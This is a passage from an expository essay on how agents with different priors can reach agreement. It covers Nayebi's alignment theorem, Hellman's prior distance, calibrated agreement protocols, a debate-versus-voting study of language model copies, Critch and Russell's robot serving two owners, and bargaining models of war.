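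The programs can avoid much of the trouble by planning ahead. Before the test, they have the same prior and no uncertainty about which copy is which, so they agree on the expected result of any plan for the meeting. For example, both can calculate that Ann's program would lose 0.05 per test on average if it bought the ticket for 0.40 whenever Bob's program offered it. They could rule out that trade in advance, even if Ann's program would otherwise accept it at the meeting.

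## A human and an AI that seek agreement without a common prior

Ann now has an AI that advises her on repairs, and their priors differ. They could observe more data together, but they may have to decide before it brings their beliefs close. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theorem under which they can still reach agreement by talking. The paper treats AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want, as one of reaching agreement. An earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), asked how long it takes a capable AI and a human to coordinate.

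### The protocol and its cost

The model has a finite list of states and a function f that gives each state a score from 0 to 1, such as how well a proposed repair would work. Ann and the AI each have their own prior and information partition. They are transparent about how they form their estimates but not about their evidence. They announce what they expect f to be, and after each message the listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else.

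They also check whether some common prior could account for the posteriors they would now have in every state. Once one fits, they both adopt it and continue with Aaronson's protocol until their estimates are close. Nayebi concludes that the whole process takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. N is the number of agents, M is the number of functions they must agree on, and D is the largest number of states for any one function. The agents accept a gap of up to ε between their estimates, and a probability of up to δ that some gap is larger. The first term covers the search for a common prior and the second the conversation after that.

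For Ann, one AI and one function, the formula reduces to D + 1/(ε²δ²), apart from constant factors. With D = 1,000 states and ε and δ both 0.1, this is 11,000. With five agents and ten functions, the second term alone is about 780 billion. The first term can be even larger, because 30 yes-or-no facts already produce about a billion states.

Nayebi also proves worst-case lower bounds, measured in bits, though particular agents may need far fewer. Here ν is the distance between the agents' priors, and D is now the smallest number of states for any one function instead of the largest.

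| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Protocols that leave the agents' beliefs closer together than their priors were | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Protocols that first build a common prior, with each bit changing the odds by a limited factor | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

All three bounds grow in proportion to M, and Nayebi concludes that people should align AI systems to a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values. Ann and the AI have to reconcile their beliefs about the situation, but every agent in the model uses the same f, so the model leaves out any difference in how they would score it.

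These counts also ignore the work of calculating each message. Nayebi gives an upper bound on this work for agents with limited computing power who must be hard to tell apart from perfect Bayesians. Even for two agents with a common prior, one function and a very loose standard of agreement, the bound has about 19 trillion digits.

### How far apart two priors are

The distance ν comes from Hellman's *Almost Common Priors*. Suppose Ann gives a leak a probability of 0.6, the AI gives it 0.4, and neither has private information. Their probabilities differ by 0.2 for a leak and 0.2 for a sound valve, so ν is 0.4. Hellman divides this by the number of agents, which gives 0.2 here. If the agents have private information, several priors may fit each agent's posteriors, and ν is the distance between the closest pair, with one prior for each agent.

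With Hellman's version of the measure, if two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, they can't differ by more than the prior distance. Ann's and the AI's probabilities differ by exactly that distance. The no-bet test generalises similarly: if no one can win or lose more than 1, no bet lets all the parties openly expect to gain more than the prior distance. If that distance is one billionth, two people must stake about a billion dollars for each to expect to gain a dollar, so agents whose priors are almost common will find hardly any bets worth making.

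The measure depends on present beliefs, so the priors that agents started from may not matter. In Hellman's example, one agent's prior over eight states gives 1/9 to each of the first six and 1/6 to each of the last two. The other's gives 1/16 to each of the first four and 3/16 to each of the last four. The distance between these priors is about 0.19. The first agent then learns whether the state is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–8, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. This evidence settles everything they had disagreed about, and each now thinks all the states it can't rule out are equally likely. A common prior of 1/8 for every state would have led to the same posteriors, so the distance is now zero.

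Hellman proves that more information can never increase the prior distance for the model as a whole, but agents can still move apart in the situation they are actually in. Suppose Ann and the AI both give a fire probability 0.1. If there is a fire, Ann thinks the pump has failed with probability 0.9, and the AI thinks so with probability 0.1. Their prior distance is 0.08. An alarm then tells both of them whether there is a fire. The distance drops to zero, because a prior that rules out fire matches what both believe when the alarm is silent and implies no particular beliefs for when it rings. But if the alarm rings, Ann gives pump failure a probability of 0.9 and the AI gives it 0.1. Lipman's stricter definition, under which a common prior must give every cell a probability above zero, avoids this problem.

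### Counting cells

To guarantee that a common prior will eventually fit, Hellman and Nayebi rely on a condition from Hellman and Samet. Count the cells in both agents' partitions. Then count the common-knowledge cells, which are the separate groups of states that one can't leave by moving from dot to dot inside the agents' loops. For two agents, any posteriors whatever fit a common prior if

cells in both partitions = states + common-knowledge cells.

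Suppose there are three states. Ann can't tell 1 from 2, so her cells are {1,2} and {3}. The AI can't tell 2 from 3, so its cells are {1} and {2,3}. These cells connect all three states, so there is one common-knowledge cell. The condition holds because the number of Ann's and the AI's cells (4) equals the number of states (3) plus the number of common-knowledge cells (1).

Suppose Ann started with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three states, and the AI with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. In her cell {1,2}, Ann thinks state 1 is three times as likely as state 2. In its cell {2,3}, the AI thinks state 3 is three times as likely as state 2. A prior of 3/7, 1/7 and 3/7 fits both. Some common prior would fit any other odds too, because Ann's odds link only states 1 and 2, the AI's link only states 2 and 3, and nothing links 3 back to 1. But neither of them ever held the prior that fits. When they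 then use Aaronson's protocol, their probability of agreeing within the limit is calculated from this constructed prior.

But if Ann and the AI showed each other their evidence, they would know the state. In state 2, for instance, Ann's {1,2} and the AI's {2,3} overlap only in 2. A drawing can show that the same is true whenever two agents meet the condition. The drawing has a point for every cell and, for every state, a line from Ann's cell containing that state to the AI's cell containing it. The common-knowledge cells are the separate pieces of the drawing.

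Before any lines are drawn, there are as many pieces as points. Each new line either joins two pieces, reducing their number by one, or connects two points already in the same piece, which closes a loop. The number of pieces therefore equals the number of points minus the number of lines only if no line closes a loop. This is the condition above, so a drawing that meets it has no loops. If two states shared a cell for Ann and also for the AI, their lines would join the same two points and form a loop. Each of Ann's cells therefore shares at most one state with each of the AI's, and pooling their evidence always reveals the state. With more than two agents, a similar argument shows that any two of them could identify the state by pooling their evidence.

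This makes the guarantee much less useful for transparent agents. When it applies, they could have exchanged their evidence at the start and become certain of the answer, whatever their priors.

Talking also can't bring about the condition when the agents' pooled evidence leaves two states open. A message can pass on only what the speaker knows, so no conversation will separate those states, and the drawing will always contain a loop. If the agents also disagree about the odds between the two states, no common prior that gives both positive probability will fit their beliefs.

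Hellman's own theorem doesn't have this limitation, because it concerns new information from any source. If two agents start with c cells between them, a common prior must fit after at most D − c + 1 steps, each of which splits at least one cell. Two agents who know nothing about three states need at most two steps. This bound holds however far apart their priors were, but at least one agent has to get new information about the world.

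### Two agents with nothing to tell each other

Ann and the AI have no private information about the valve, and their priors for a leak are 0.6 and 0.4. There are two states, and each agent has one cell containing both. They need three cells in total and have two, so one more step would be enough. In that step, one of them would have to find out whether the valve leaks.

Ann announces 0.6. The AI knew she would, so it rules nothing out. It then announces 0.4, and she learns nothing either. No common prior fits these beliefs. They can repeat their numbers forever without reaching the second stage of the protocol.

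Nayebi's theorem is supposed to cover agents with any priors, but a lemma in its proof, about how quickly the agents learn, makes an assumption that is false here. According to the lemma, until the agents agree, one of them will receive a surprising message and rule out some states within a number of messages proportional to N. This is true of agents with a common prior, because if no message could surprise them, their estimates would be common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. Without a common prior, the lemma needs a separate assumption, that disagreement always leads one of them to learn more about the world. Under that assumption, Ann or the AI would learn the state of the valve and a common prior would fit, but their messages do not reveal that state.

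One could instead read the protocol's instruction to adopt a common prior as requiring one even if none fits. Ann and the AI might both switch to 0.5, for example. They would then agree, but only because they had decided to, and nothing in the protocol favors 0.5 over any other number.

### Calibration instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* relies on a track record instead of priors. A doctor and a program see a new patient every day. They take turns predicting some outcome until their numbers are within ε of each other, and later both learn the outcome. Each must be calibrated given the other's last prediction. For example, on the days when the doctor said 0.4 and the program answered 0.7, the outcome must have occurred 70 percent of the time.

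If both meet this requirement over a long enough series of days, then on all but a fraction δ of the days they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound, and the proof is similar, but uses observed frequencies in place of a prior. On the days in the example, the doctor's average squared error is 0.30 and the program's is 0.21, a difference of 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 gap between their predictions. So as long as they remain more than ε apart on at least a fraction δ of the days, each round lowers the average squared error by more than δε². The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can't be more than 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

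The requirement is also practical to meet, because the paper gives an efficient way to turn any predictive model into one that stays approximately calibrated whoever it talks to. If ε and δ are both 0.1, agreement on a number takes at most 1,000 rounds. If the parties only recommend actions to each other, they agree once each thinks the other's recommendation is at most ε worse than its own. This takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for the same values, however many outcomes are possible. This kind of agreement may be enough for agents who only need to act together.

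Suppose Ann and the AI assess one valve of the same type every day, and Ann always says 0.6 while the AI always says 0.4. The valves can't leak on both 60 percent and 40 percent of the days, so at least one of them is not calibrated and has to change. Both may be updating correctly by Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian is sure to be calibrated only if its prior is correct. The method therefore requires agents to be right on average, which the usual definition of rationality does not. It leads them to agree for the same reason that watching a long series of tosses did. If there is only one valve, they have no record to check, so the method can't determine which number they should use.

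Calibrated agents can also agree without using all their evidence, as Ann and Bob did when asked whether their privately tossed coins matched. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, find a condition that prevents this. The condition is that whenever some prediction rule based on both parties' data beats a constant guess, a rule based on one party's data alone also beats it, if only slightly. The coin example doesn't meet this condition, because neither coin alone gives any clue about whether the two match. If the condition holds and the parties meet a somewhat stronger requirement than calibration, their final predictions are as accurate as the best rule that uses both parties' data. Collina and colleagues also show that two Bayesians with a common and correct prior who talk until they agree will predict at least as well as the best linear formula based on all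 their data, whatever that prior is.

### Copies of a language model that debate

Language models usually exchange answers and reasons, not probabilities. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether this helps them find the truth. Five copies of the same model answered a question, then read one another's answers and answered again for two, three or five rounds. The researchers compared a majority vote after the last round with a vote on the first answers. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and seven sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when every copy could read all the others' answers.

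| | One copy | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen, school mathematics | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, professional medicine | 78.7 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, average of all seven | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama, average of all seven | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 67.6 |

Voting without debate did better on average than any form of debate tested, including versions where each copy read only some of the others' answers or a central copy combined the answers. In a test with a larger Qwen model, voting still accounted for most of the improvement over a single copy.

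These figures also roughly show how often the copies made the same mistakes before they talked. On arithmetic, if five copies were each right 81.4 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. The vote was right even more often, which is possible because wrong answers can differ and split the vote. In medicine, independent errors would have given a majority the right answer about 93 percent of the time, but the vote was right only 79.4 percent of the time. The copies there must have been mostly wrong about the same questions, and often in the same way.

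In medicine, debate scored about one point higher than the vote, and the score was the same after two, three and five rounds. This suggests that the groups had settled on their answers, about a fifth of which were wrong. In arithmetic, the copies had made different mistakes, which a vote could remove. But after five rounds of debate, a vote was right only 67 percent of the time, less often than a single copy working alone.

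Choi and colleagues explain the poor results of debate with a simple model. Each copy has a number for each possible answer, and gives that answer with a probability proportional to its number. After reading the others, it adds 1 to an answer's number for every copy that gave it, including itself. Suppose all five copies start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right. The expected probability after one round is therefore

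(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6,

the same as before. If all five happen to give the wrong answer, it drops to 3/10, and if all five are right, it rises to 8/10. Choi and colleagues prove that such changes always cancel out on average, so debate alone doesn't make the copies more likely to be right.

The copies in this example do agree, with the same probabilities after every round, because they start with the same numbers and read the same answers. Over many rounds these probabilities settle at values that depend largely on which answers came up by chance at the start. A Bayesian who knew that all five had started from identical beliefs, with no other evidence, would have learned nothing from their answers. The copies treat one another's guesses as evidence, so they become confident together without learning anything about the question.

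A vote on independent answers works differently. If each copy gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, Choi and colleagues' bound implies that a vote among 5,000 copies would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. But if the copies favour a wrong answer, as they seem to for many of the medical questions, adding copies makes a wrong result more likely. Debate did improve when the researchers gave correct answers more influence than wrong ones, but this added information about which answers were correct that the copies' own exchange had not supplied.

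### What a network's weights reveal

These copies had identical weights, so they differed only in the random choices they made while answering. Two different networks would have to determine their priors before they could compare them. The obvious way is to ask a network the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If 40 percent of its answers are that the valve leaks, one could treat 0.4 as its probability of a leak.

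But that percentage depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Suppose a network gives a one-word answer and chooses "leak" 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same weights produce "leak" about 31 percent of the time, and at zero they never do. The network could instead state a probability in words, but that probability may not match the frequency of its replies.

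The percentage also doesn't show how much new evidence would change the network's answers. In Choi and colleagues' model, a copy with the numbers 3 and 2 and a copy with 30 and 20 both give the first answer 60 percent of the time. After five votes for the second answer, the first copy drops to 30 percent and the second only to about 55. To tell the copies apart, one has to compare their percentages after the evidence as well as before it.

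Differences about rare events are especially hard to find by sampling. Nayebi shows that agents who learn about each other's priors only from samples may need about 1/ν samples before the conversation starts, or about a million if their priors differ by one part in a million. Access to the weights can help, because a program can use them to calculate the probability of any short reply directly. But if a network reasons at length before it answers, it can reach the same answer in an enormous number of ways, and the program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them or go back to sampling.

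Even a complete list of these probabilities would describe the network after training, so with respect to its training data they are more like posteriors than priors. The network's replies before training may not supply a prior either, because they come from random weights, and training adjusts those weights in small steps to reduce errors, which need not be Bayesian updating. Someone can therefore learn from the weights that Ann's AI would give a leak a probability of 0.4, and how it would respond to a warning, even if the weights contain no earlier probability from which it derived the 0.4.

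## One agent acting for two owners with different beliefs

Ann and Bob have different priors and jointly own a robot that is about to divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so the second half adds only 10. Neither cares about its colour, but Ann is 90 percent sure it will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

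Critch and Russell (2017) use this example in *Servant of Many Masters* to ask how one agent should act for two owners with different beliefs. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, even though they still disagree about the cake's likely color.

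The policy is in effect an agreeable bet, with half a cake as each owner's stake. Because the second half is worth less than the first, the owners have to be fairly confident to want the bet. Someone who is right with probability p expects 30p from the bet, which is more than the 20 from the split only if p is above 2/3. If Ann and Bob were each 60 percent sure, they would expect 18 from the bet and prefer the split.

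### Harsanyi's theorem and fixed weights

The best-known theorem about acting for several people also comes from John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. Suppose the members of a group and the group itself all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

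The argument is roughly that if the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, how it values an option can depend only on the members' expected utilities. Choosing between two options by lot averages each member's expected utilities for the two, and it must average the group's in the same way. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities meets this condition.

A robot built on this model would give Ann's utility a fixed weight r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. After seeing the cake, it would compare three scores: 30r for giving Ann everything, 20 for the split, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour. The robot gives Ann the cake if r is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3, and otherwise splits it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, it could use the colour to break a tie, but one owner would still get at most half the cake. So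 no fixed weight can give both owners the 27 they expect from the bet. This doesn't refute Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that everyone has the same probabilities.

### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell look for Pareto-optimal policies, which no other policy can improve on for one owner, by that owner's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Imagine a chart with a point for every policy, showing the value Ann expects from it on one axis and the value Bob expects on the other. Because the robot can choose between policies by lot, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. Every Pareto-optimal point is then the best one for some pair of weights, so the robot's policy must maximise

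w_A × (value Ann expects) + w_B × (value Bob expects).

Ann's expected value has one part for each colour, which is the probability she gives that colour times the value to her of what the robot then does. Bob's has the same form. Since the robot can choose a separate action for each colour, on seeing red it should maximise

w_A × P_A(red) × (value to Ann) + w_B × P_B(red) × (value to Bob).

After each observation, the robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that owner's prior gave to what it saw. In longer tasks, it uses Ann's beliefs to predict how well an action will serve Ann, and Bob's to predict how well it will serve Bob, so nobody has to choose a single probability for the robot to use. If the owners have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

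Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Their weights are now in the proportion 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Ann everything scores 27, the split scores 18 + 2 = 20, and giving Bob everything scores 3, so Ann gets the cake. If it is green, Bob gets it. Other starting weights lead to other policies:

| What the robot does | Value Ann expects | Value Bob expects | Ann's share of the starting weight |
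|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Ann everything | 30 | 0 | above 0.95 |
| Red: everything to Ann. Green: split | 29 | 18 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Red: everything to Ann. Green: everything to Bob | 27 | 27 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| Red: split. Green: everything to Bob | 18 | 29 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Gives Bob everything | 0 | 30 | below 0.05 |
| Always splits | 20 | 20 | none |

If the robot had to divide the cake without seeing its colour, the weights would not change, and the disagreement about colour would make no difference.

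Equal weights don't guarantee that both owners gain. If Ann is 95 percent sure of red and Bob only 55 percent sure of green, a robot with equal weights still bets. Ann expects 28.5, but Bob expects 16.5, less than he would get from the split. Both would expect more than the split gives them if the robot tossed a coin between betting and a policy that splits a red cake and gives Bob a green one. Ann would then expect 23.75 and Bob 21. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, stresses that Pareto optimality alone isn't enough for a bargain. A policy that ignores Bob completely is also Pareto-optimal, but Bob will refuse any policy he thinks worse than what he could get without a deal.

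The weights change by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule. The robot acts as if it were unsure whether the cake is probably red and only Ann's wishes count, or the cake is probably green and only Bob's wishes count. A red cake is evidence for the first possibility. Critch calls this uncertainty a fiction and notes that people usually think it a mistake to mix facts and values this way. But a robot that does not act like this leaves its owners with a bet that both would still like to make.

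The robot is also safe from the outsider who made a guaranteed profit by selling tickets to Ann and Bob, because a policy that wastes money either owner could use is not Pareto-optimal.

### A robot on a frozen lake

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the rule in a simple simulation. A robot crosses a grid that represents a frozen lake. One owner, again called Ann, wants it to reach one goal and believes every move works as intended. Bob wants it to reach a different goal and believes the ice is slippery, so that a fifth of all moves end on the wrong square.

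In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The robot set off towards Bob's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to Ann's. Ann had given each success a probability of 1 and Bob 0.8, so each success multiplied her weight relative to his by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Ann had thought this impossible, so her weight dropped to zero and the robot headed for Bob's goal.

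Ann lost all her influence because she had given slips a probability of zero. If she had given them 1 percent, the first slip would have cut her relative weight to a twentieth, and she could have recovered some of it later. An owner who wants to keep some influence should therefore not rule out what the other expects.

Desai and colleagues also simulated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step. On the solid ice, Bob's expected reward stayed high until the robot turned, then fell sharply. In the second run, Ann's fell sharply right away. At such moments, the losing owner may be tempted to end the cooperation.

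### One prior and one utility function

A more ordinary robot, with one probability for red and one utility for each way of sharing the cake, can't respect everything Ann and Bob agree on without siding with one of them.

Both owners prefer the bet, which each values at 27, to a lottery that gives Ann the whole cake with an 80 percent chance and Bob with a 20 percent chance. The lottery is worth 24 to her and 6 to him. Suppose the robot would rather give the cake to Ann than to Bob. It will then prefer the bet to the lottery only if it thinks red is more than 80 percent likely. The owners would still prefer the bet if Ann's chance in the lottery were raised to anything below 90 percent, so to share their preference in every such case, the robot must think red is at least 90 percent likely. If its probability must also stay within the range of theirs, it must equal Ann's.

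If the robot would rather give the cake to Bob, the same reasoning leads to Bob's probability. If it doesn't care who gets the cake, it is indifferent between the bet and the lottery, although neither owner is.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved more generally, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, that a group must take its beliefs from a single member if its beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, it adopts any belief they all share, and its decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

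Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995 for a group and members who all satisfy Savage's axioms. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) summarises it. If the group must share every strict preference that its members have in common, it must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. If it must also be indifferent whenever all its members are, and adopt any member's strict preference that no other member opposes, no such group preference exists. The theorem needs some technical conditions, chiefly that the members differ enough in both beliefs and tastes.

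These results don't apply to Critch and Russell's robot because its preference about who gets the cake can depend on the colour, which neither owner cares about. In Savage's theory, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on such details. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, describe a similar drawback in other work that respects every unanimous preference, where the group no longer maximises expected utility in Savage's sense. This may matter little for a robot, since it can still follow a consistent plan and its owners judge it by what it does for them.

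### The duel

The other way out is to deny that a group should respect every unanimous preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who are considering a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85 percent sure that he will win. Each therefore expects

0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10

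from the duel, and both want to fight. If they agreed about who was likely to win, at least one of them would back out.

Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for incompatible reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they dislike the old way of life and think foreign goods and people will end it. Others love the old way of life and think the bridge will bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argued that an outside organisation should not treat this unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge, because the citizens' reasons conflict.

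In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) require that some single belief could justify a trade for everyone involved. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. The cake bet fails this test because Ann would need red to be more than 2/3 likely and Bob would need it to be less than 1/3 likely. The duel also fails, because each gentleman would need a more than 5/6 chance of winning.

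These arguments are mainly about what a planner should approve. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society can't justify the duel by the gentlemen's agreement, not that the duel shouldn't take place. Ann and Bob aren't asking a planner for permission, so spurious unanimity doesn't prevent them from building their robot, but it does give each of them a reason to wonder whether the robot is a good idea.

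### Averaging beliefs instead

The impossibility disappears if a planner has to respect unanimity only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proved that the planner must then use a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, a planner for Ann and Bob would give red a probability of 1/2. The total value is 30 for the bet, whatever the colour, and 40 for the split, so the planner would split the cake.

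With this kind of averaging, the planner's belief depends on whether the averaging comes before or after updating on the evidence. In the valve example, Ann's prior for a leak was 1/2 and Bob's was 1/5, which average 0.35. Updating that average on the warning gives about 0.52. But after the warning, Ann was at 2/3 and Bob at 1/3, which average 0.50.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) shows that a geometric average solves the problem. For two people with equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. In the valve example, the average is 1/3 before the warning and 1/2 after it, and updating 1/3 by Bayes' rule also gives 1/2. Dietrich proves that, with three or more states and under mild conditions, only groups that combine beliefs geometrically and utilities by a weighted sum can be fully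 rational over time.

Pivato and Tchouante object to using one theorem to settle both what a group should believe and how much each member's interests should count. They argue that the first is a question about evidence and the second a question of ethics. Their own theorem yields a weighted sum of utilities but leaves the group's beliefs open. Critch and Russell's rule instead links the two questions, because an owner who predicts well gains influence over what the robot tries to achieve.

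Sharing a range of priors doesn't remove the problem either. If the evidence supports only a range, Ann and Bob might both accept every probability of red from 10 to 90 percent. Both can then deny that the split is at least as good as the bet, Ann because of the priors near 90 percent and Bob because of those near 10. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls this another form of spurious unanimity and finds that it leads to a new impossibility result even when everyone has the same set of priors.

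### What each owner risks

The disagreement makes the robot more attractive to both owners, which Critch and Russell see as an advantage. They have in mind two nations that could either share a powerful AI system or race to build their own, which would leave less time to make the systems safe. If a shared system takes account of the nations' different beliefs, each will expect to benefit more from it and have less reason to race.

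But Ann and Bob can't both get what they expect. They expect 27 each, or 54 in total, and the bet always produces 30 in total. Whatever the true chance of red, at least one of them has a true expected value of 15 or less, compared with 20 from the split. They are similarly optimistic about their influence. Each starts with half the weight and expects to have 82 percent, on average, after the robot sees the cake.

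Over a longer period, one owner may lose nearly all their weight, depending on how the two priors are related. Suppose Ann and Bob build a robot with equal weights before they toss the bent coin. Their predictions gradually converge, so the weights settle, and if half the tosses land heads, Ann ends up with about two thirds of the weight. Suppose instead that one owner is certain a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and the other is certain it lands heads 75 percent of the time. If 15 of the first 20 tosses land heads, the second owner's weight will be more than 5,000 times the first's.

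An owner who has lost these bets would want to leave the arrangement. Critch and Russell recognise that it works only if the owners stick to it after the robot has settled their bets, and two nations might not. In the merger that Dai imagined, two AIs shut themselves down and leave everything to a successor, so neither can back out after losing, but each has to trust the successor before seeing any results.

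An owner can also gain by lying about her beliefs, as the cake example shows. One referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought that the rule discourages lying, because it rewards owners whose models predict well. But suppose Ann claims to be only 50 percent sure that the cake is red. If it is red, the weights are in the proportion 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they are 0.5 to 0.9, and the robot now splits the cake, because splitting it scores 28 and giving Bob everything scores 27. By her real beliefs, Ann now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob's expected value falls to 18.

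Critch listed honest reporting among the unsolved problems. Programs that can read each other's priors could catch a false report, so such a merger may need disclosure even though it doesn't need agreement. A second referee pointed out that people may be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work, and that they often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

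### After each has heard the other out

Critch and Russell assume that each owner knows the other's beliefs, has already taken them into account, and doesn't want to change their own any further. They call this a persistent disagreement and say the assumption is critical.

Suppose Ann and Bob both started with a probability of 1/2 for each colour, and each then got a separate hint that is right 90 percent of the time. Ann's hint pointed to red and Bob's to green. If they build the robot before they talk, each expects 27 from the bet. Once they compare hints, both return to 1/2 and expect only 15, so they would prefer the split.

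Averaging the owners' probabilities can mislead when they have private information, even if the owners agree. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls, of which only a few are white, say 10 percent. The first person puts the ball back before the second draws. Both draw white, and each must judge whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each knows only their own draw, so each gives "even" a probability of 10 percent, the chance that the other also drew white. Any average of their answers is also 10 percent. But someone who knows how they reasoned can tell that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

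Critch suggests that owners might trade information for influence. If Bob has seen something that Ann has not, she could give up some of her weight in return for hearing about it. Transparent agents have no private information to trade, so for them the assumption holds as long as neither wants to revise its prior.

But the assumption is only that the owners *don't want* to revise their beliefs, and they may be wrong to refuse. The robot would treat two careful forecasters the same as two programs whose priors of 0.9 and 0.1 came from a programmer's coin toss. If those programs later accepted Hanson's argument and both moved to 0.5, each would value the bet at 15 and the split at 20, but the robot would still carry out the bet.

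## Two rivals who each expect to win

Ann and Bob both claim a mine worth 1. They can merge into one agent that works the mine for both, or fight over it. The winner gets the whole mine, but fighting costs each side 0.1. Each values a share of the mine in proportion to its size.

Suppose they agree that Ann would win with probability p. She expects p − 0.1 from fighting and Bob expects (1 − p) − 0.1, so neither will accept a deal worth less. Whatever p is, these minimums add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to share. If Ann's chance is 0.9, for example, she demands 0.8 and Bob demands nothing. An essay from IGCC (2025), a research institute on international conflict, makes the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

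Now suppose each gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning. Each expects 0.6 from fighting, so a merger would have to give them at least 1.2 in total, but the mine is worth only 1. However they divide it, at least one of them would rather fight. Further disclosure can't help, because they have already told each other all their evidence and their priors.

Different priors don't always prevent a deal. A deal exists as long as the chances of winning the rivals give themselves add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting, or 1.2 here. If each gave itself 0.55, each would demand only 0.45. If fighting cost each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, even rivals who each gave themselves 0.7 could agree, but only to an equal split. So Ann and Bob need to roughly agree on each side's chances, but they don't need a common prior.

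They could bet on the cake's colour because the robot would see it. The equivalent deal here would give the mine to whoever would have won the fight. Each values that deal at 0.7, which is better than fighting, but if they don't fight, they never find out who would have won.

### Why rational states fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used the same arithmetic to ask why rational states ever go to war. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for all of it. If each puts its chance of winning at 50 percent, both prefer any split that gives each more than $30 to fighting. If each is sure it would win, each demands at least $80, and no split can satisfy both.

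Leaders might overrate their chances because they believe nationalist rhetoric, because they analyse a complicated world differently, or because they have private information. Fearon accepted the Harsanyi doctrine, so he counted only private information as a fully rational explanation. But states could share their private information, reach a common estimate, and find a deal. So Fearon also had to explain why they don't share it.

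His answer was that they have reasons to bluff or to hide what they know. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Revealing this might have won concessions from Russia, but a state can lose the advantage of its plans and capabilities by revealing them.

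On this account, full disclosure would prevent wars that come from conflicting estimates, though states might still fight because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon argued that even states with conflicting estimates should know that there is only one true probability of victory, and so that some deal is better for both than war. Ann and Bob can accept this and still fail to find the deal. Ann thinks her chance of winning is 0.7, so she believes both sides would do better than fighting if she got between 0.6 and 0.8 of the mine. Bob thinks her chance is 0.3, so he puts the range between 0.2 and 0.4.

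### Differing priors in the theory of war

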